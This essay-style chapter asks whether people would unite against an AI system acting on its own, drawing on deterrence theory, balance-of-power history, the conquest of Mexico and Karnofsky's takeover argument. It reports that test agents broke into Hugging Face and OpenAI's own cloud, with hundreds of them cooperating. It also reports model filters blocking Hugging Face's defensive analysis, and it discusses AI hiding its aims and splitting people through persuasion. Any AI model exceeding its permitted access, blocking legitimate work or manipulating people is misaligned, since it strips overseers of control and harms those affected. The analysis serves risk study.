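In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can deter one another from racing to dominate through AI, even without an agreement. A great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival complete dominance or endanger everyone by getting out of control. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, might bomb data centres. Each side would hold back because it knew this.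 They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make deterrence more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities. It also recommends keeping dangerous chips and models away from terrorists, and making more chips in the United States so that the country stays competitive.

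The plan needs no treaty or world authority, and governments already know how to spy on and sabotage each other. But the threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter them. If a government would gain G by reaching superintelligence first and lose L if a rival sabotaged the attempt, it will hold back only if the chance of sabotage is greater than G ÷ (G + L). If it would lose some data centres and a year's work but stands to gain nine times as much, that chance must be above 90%. During the Cold War, a country stood to lose its cities, so even a moderate chance of retaliation was frightening.

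The rival also has to notice in time. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a company that is automating its own research may look much the same from outside a week before a breakthrough as a month before. A government that waits for proof may act too late, and one that acts on suspicion may bomb a nuclear-armed country over an ordinary training run. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that governments will make these threats whatever anyone recommends, so clear limits are better than vague ones. That is true, but the two sides would need an agreement to allow inspections, which would help each see whether the other had crossed a limit.

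Deterrence could make a treaty easier to reach by convincing each leader that racing will not bring a safe victory. But deterrence gives middle powers hardly any say, although a war over data centres would affect them too. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, and that AI researchers would have to leave their "default path".

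## Whether people would unite against an AI system acting on its own

Bargaining with an AI company or voting out a government would not help much against an AI system that had escaped its makers' control and was working against people in general. Many people expect that humanity would unite against such a system. Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly in 1987 that he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced an alien threat, and an uncontrolled AI would be the closest thing to one.

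There are sound reasons to hope that people would unite against such a system. If it threatened to kill everyone, every government would lose more from the disaster than from preventing it, and nobody could gain by siding with the system. People would also start with large advantages, because any AI system needs power stations and chip factories that people run.

People would have to get through five steps to unite against an AI system acting on its own. Somebody has to notice what the system is doing, and then work out that no government or criminal gang ordered it. Other people have to believe this, see a threat to themselves and not only to a rival, and act while they can still win. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is about 33%. At 95% per step, it is about 77%.

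These percentages are made up, and the calculation leaves out second chances. The number of people who have to join also matters. If the system runs in one data centre, the operator can switch it off alone, but if copies run in 40 countries, a single government that shelters them can undo the work of the other 39.

### Why states often fail to combine

Political scientists call it balancing when states combine or arm against a threatening power, and bandwagoning when they join the stronger side. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argues that states balance against the state that threatens them most, whereas in the traditional theory they balance against the strongest. How threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, how well it can attack and what others think it intends. Germany's aggression can explain why the United States, Britain and the Soviet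 Union combined against it in the Second World War. Power alone cannot, because they outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1.

An AI system that could attack power grids over the internet would be close to everyone and able to do great harm, but its intentions would be much harder to judge. Walt notes that the slow response to Nazi Germany ended once events had made Hitler's aims clear. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give people no such evidence of its aims. Walt's main evidence comes from Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, whose governments faced human rivals with armies and borders.

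States can also do too little about a danger, either because they fail to recognise it or choose not to react. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls this underbalancing. His full definition, quoted in Stangler's review of *Unanswered Threats*, covers only cases where the state's own efforts were essential to stop "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor". Schweller's later book of the same name traces underbalancing to domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about the threat or be divided among themselves, society may be split, or the government may be too insecure to ask for sacrifices. His cases include Britain and France between the two world wars.

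The United States in 2026 had at least the first of these problems. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. An attack might end such disagreements, as war did in Britain. But France lost to Germany in 1940, and larger allies had to free it four years later.

The longer historical record is also discouraging. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents eight studies of state systems outside modern Europe, from Assyria to early modern East Asia, in which one power repeatedly came to dominate. The book also includes a wider survey of more than 40 state systems over 7,500 years, in which balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, according to Oxford University Press (2019).

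Kaufman and colleagues draw on Olson's theory to explain the failures. Each state hoped others would do the fighting, especially if it was far from the front. States were often unsure which power was the real danger, and sometimes helped a new empire by opposing an old one. A rising power could also buy off its opponents one at a time. Qin, which had conquered all its rivals in China by 221 BC, broke up their alliances with bribes and separate deals.

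Modern Europe avoided domination partly because new powers such as Russia and the United States kept entering from outside. Humanity would have no outside power to call on against an AI system. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), a scholar who had reviewed four books on the theory concluded that only a weak version of it might survive the evidence.

These conquerors wanted subjects to tax, so a state that surrendered could usually expect most of its people to live. People would have much less reason to surrender to an AI system that had no use for them, but only if they knew this.

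### The conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from salt and cotton, fought him briefly and then joined him. Tens of thousands of local soldiers took part in the final siege, alongside fewer than a thousand Spaniards.

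In 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of the capital, Aztec envoys asked Tlaxcala to join them against the newcomers. One Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, was in favour, but the ruling council refused. An alliance then would probably have destroyed Cortés. The council already knew the Aztecs as enemies, but had no way to predict what Spanish rule would bring. Tlaxcala won privileges under Spain, though epidemics killed most of its people over the next century. The council's motives remain partly uncertain because much of the evidence comes from Spaniards, who, as Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, wanted to present the conquest as a just war.

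In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror does not need more power than everyone else put together. Cortés did not have that, and neither did Francisco Pizarro in Peru or Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo thinks they won because they had somewhat better technology, more experience of this kind of conquest and a talent for finding allies. An AI system might similarly win by advising one group of people in a fight against another.

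Critics reply that smallpox explains much of the invaders' success. Suppose an invader defeats a society with 10,000 times its strength. If disease had already cut the society's strength by 90%, the ratio was 1,000 to one, which is still astonishing. If the deaths also destroyed the chain of command, bringing the total loss of strength to 99.9%, the ratio was only ten to one.

The critics are right that smallpox mattered, since it killed the Aztec emperor and, by some estimates, about a third of the people around the capital before the siege. But losses reached 90% only after several later epidemics, and smallpox struck Cortés's allies too. Disease also cannot explain Albuquerque's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

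A better objection is that the three conquests are famous because they succeeded. A Spanish expedition that landed in Florida in 1528 lost nearly all of its 300 men. The three cases show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large society, but not how often this happens. They also cannot show whether an AI system would have the conquistadors' advantages, or far greater ones.

Japan had more success against stronger foreigners, though the gap in technology when American warships arrived in 1853 was at least as wide as the one Cortés exploited. Japanese officials knew that Britain had defeated China a decade earlier, and Japan built a modern army and economy without being conquered. If an AI threat resembled this case, a limited attack that everyone heard about would be a very useful warning.

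### Whether AI systems could defeat everyone

Warnings help only if people could win by uniting. Holden Karnofsky doubts that they could in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, and his argument does not require superintelligence. He writes that if AI systems with roughly human skills are about as numerous as people and are trying to disempower humanity, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

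An AI system could have many copies because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy then needs 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. The computers that trained the model could then do enough work to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky thinks the copies could earn money, hide on computers beyond their makers' reach and recruit human allies with threats or promises. He therefore expects some people to side with the AIs, as Tlaxcala sided with the Spanish against the Aztecs.

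One reply is that the copies might not work together. The attack on Hugging Face offers a little evidence. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined it, which is a lot of cooperation for agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 500 stayed out. All the agents were doing tests for the same company. Systems that rival companies had trained for different purposes might find it harder to cooperate, although they might also bargain better than rival governments do.

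Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), questions whether independent AI agents would be much more capable than people who use AI as a tool. If the agents were not, 300 million hostile copies would face billions of people with their own AI systems. This reply is convincing only if those systems stay loyal. Karnofsky's argument also depends on the hostile copies being able to keep their computers running. For the near future, people could cut the power if they knew which computers to turn off and agreed to accept the disruption.

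### How quickly people responded to the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the five steps because nobody had ordered it and several parties have published dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what OpenAI knew beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who acted, and how |
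|---|---|---|
| About late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity | Staff on duty decided not to stop the test |
| 11–13 July | The agents were inside Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It said it had told the police, but did not know who was responsible |
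| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI had not yet linked its agents to the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | It began to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible | It promised a full investigation |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | It kept its largest planned training run on hold |
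| 24–26 August | Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena | OpenAI and outside investigators published reports |

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, shut the agents out within about two days, while OpenAI, which made them, took 23 days from the June alert to connect them with the attack. OpenAI admitted in its report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Such a delay might not matter if a system stays the same size, but one that doubled its number of copies every week would be about ten times larger after 23 days. One that doubled every day would have run out of computers to run on long before then.

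Working out who was responsible depended on OpenAI's honesty. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had broken in, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It still did not know which model was involved or who was running it. If the target had been Chinese and OpenAI had kept quiet, China might well have blamed the US government, and the two countries would then have been very unlikely to unite against the system. The planned US-Chinese incident channel is meant to prevent this kind of mistaken blame.

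OpenAI's disclosure seems to have encouraged other companies to make their own. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed its incidents, which went back to April, on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI also asked outsiders to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research produced 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report.

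People believed that AI agents had carried out the attack, but they did not treat the agents as a common enemy. The attorney general investigated OpenAI. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Even Hugging Face, the victim, responded partly by using more AI. During the attack, the filters on commercial models blocked its analysis, so it had to use an open-weight model. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to its most capable models with fewer safety filters. OpenAI delayed its next flagship model, Astra, but began to release it on 3 September, according to AFP.

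This was a reasonable way to treat agents that OpenAI could switch off. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, and nobody has shown that they wanted power or tried to stay hidden for long. The dates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a more capable system that hid its actions and chose when to act, because people might notice nothing until they had already lost. It is also unclear from these dates whether a clearly hostile attack would unite people faster than this one did.

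### People who would defend an AI system

Some people might protect a system because they have grown fond of it. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a source of support. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite more protests, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

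The protesters got a company to reverse a decision within days, which few opponents of AI have managed. But they were asking for a product back and did not think it was dangerous. Many of them would presumably have given it up if it had started to attack people. Others might have refused to believe reports of attacks, particularly if the model's replies had contradicted them.

More people might defend an AI system because their income depends on it than because they are fond of it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and other firms that make their money from AI. They would have the means to resist a shutdown and a respectable reason to do it, because switching off a system that ran hospitals and banks would cause harm. A third group might defend AI because they think it deserves to win. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award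 winner who helped develop modern machine learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

Jedlička also expects some people to resist. People who feel that someone is taking away their freedom often fight to get it back, so a system that controlled more of their lives might create opponents. He uses this to criticise forecasts in which society gradually comes under AI control without resisting. His paper identifies possible causes of conflict but does not measure them, so it cannot show which side would be larger. In either case, a society divided between loyalists and rebels would be prone to underbalancing, since Schweller found that fragmented states were the most likely to respond too weakly.

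A capable system could try to widen these divisions. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Qin had to send envoys with bribes to each of its rivals, but an AI system could talk to every official and voter separately and at the same time, telling each that somebody else was the real threat.

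The study does not show that AI could persuade people to surrender, because giving money to a good cause is much easier than protecting something that may kill you. Campaigners and governments could also use persuasive AI to unite people, but they would have to start before an attack and rely on a machine that people had just learned to distrust.
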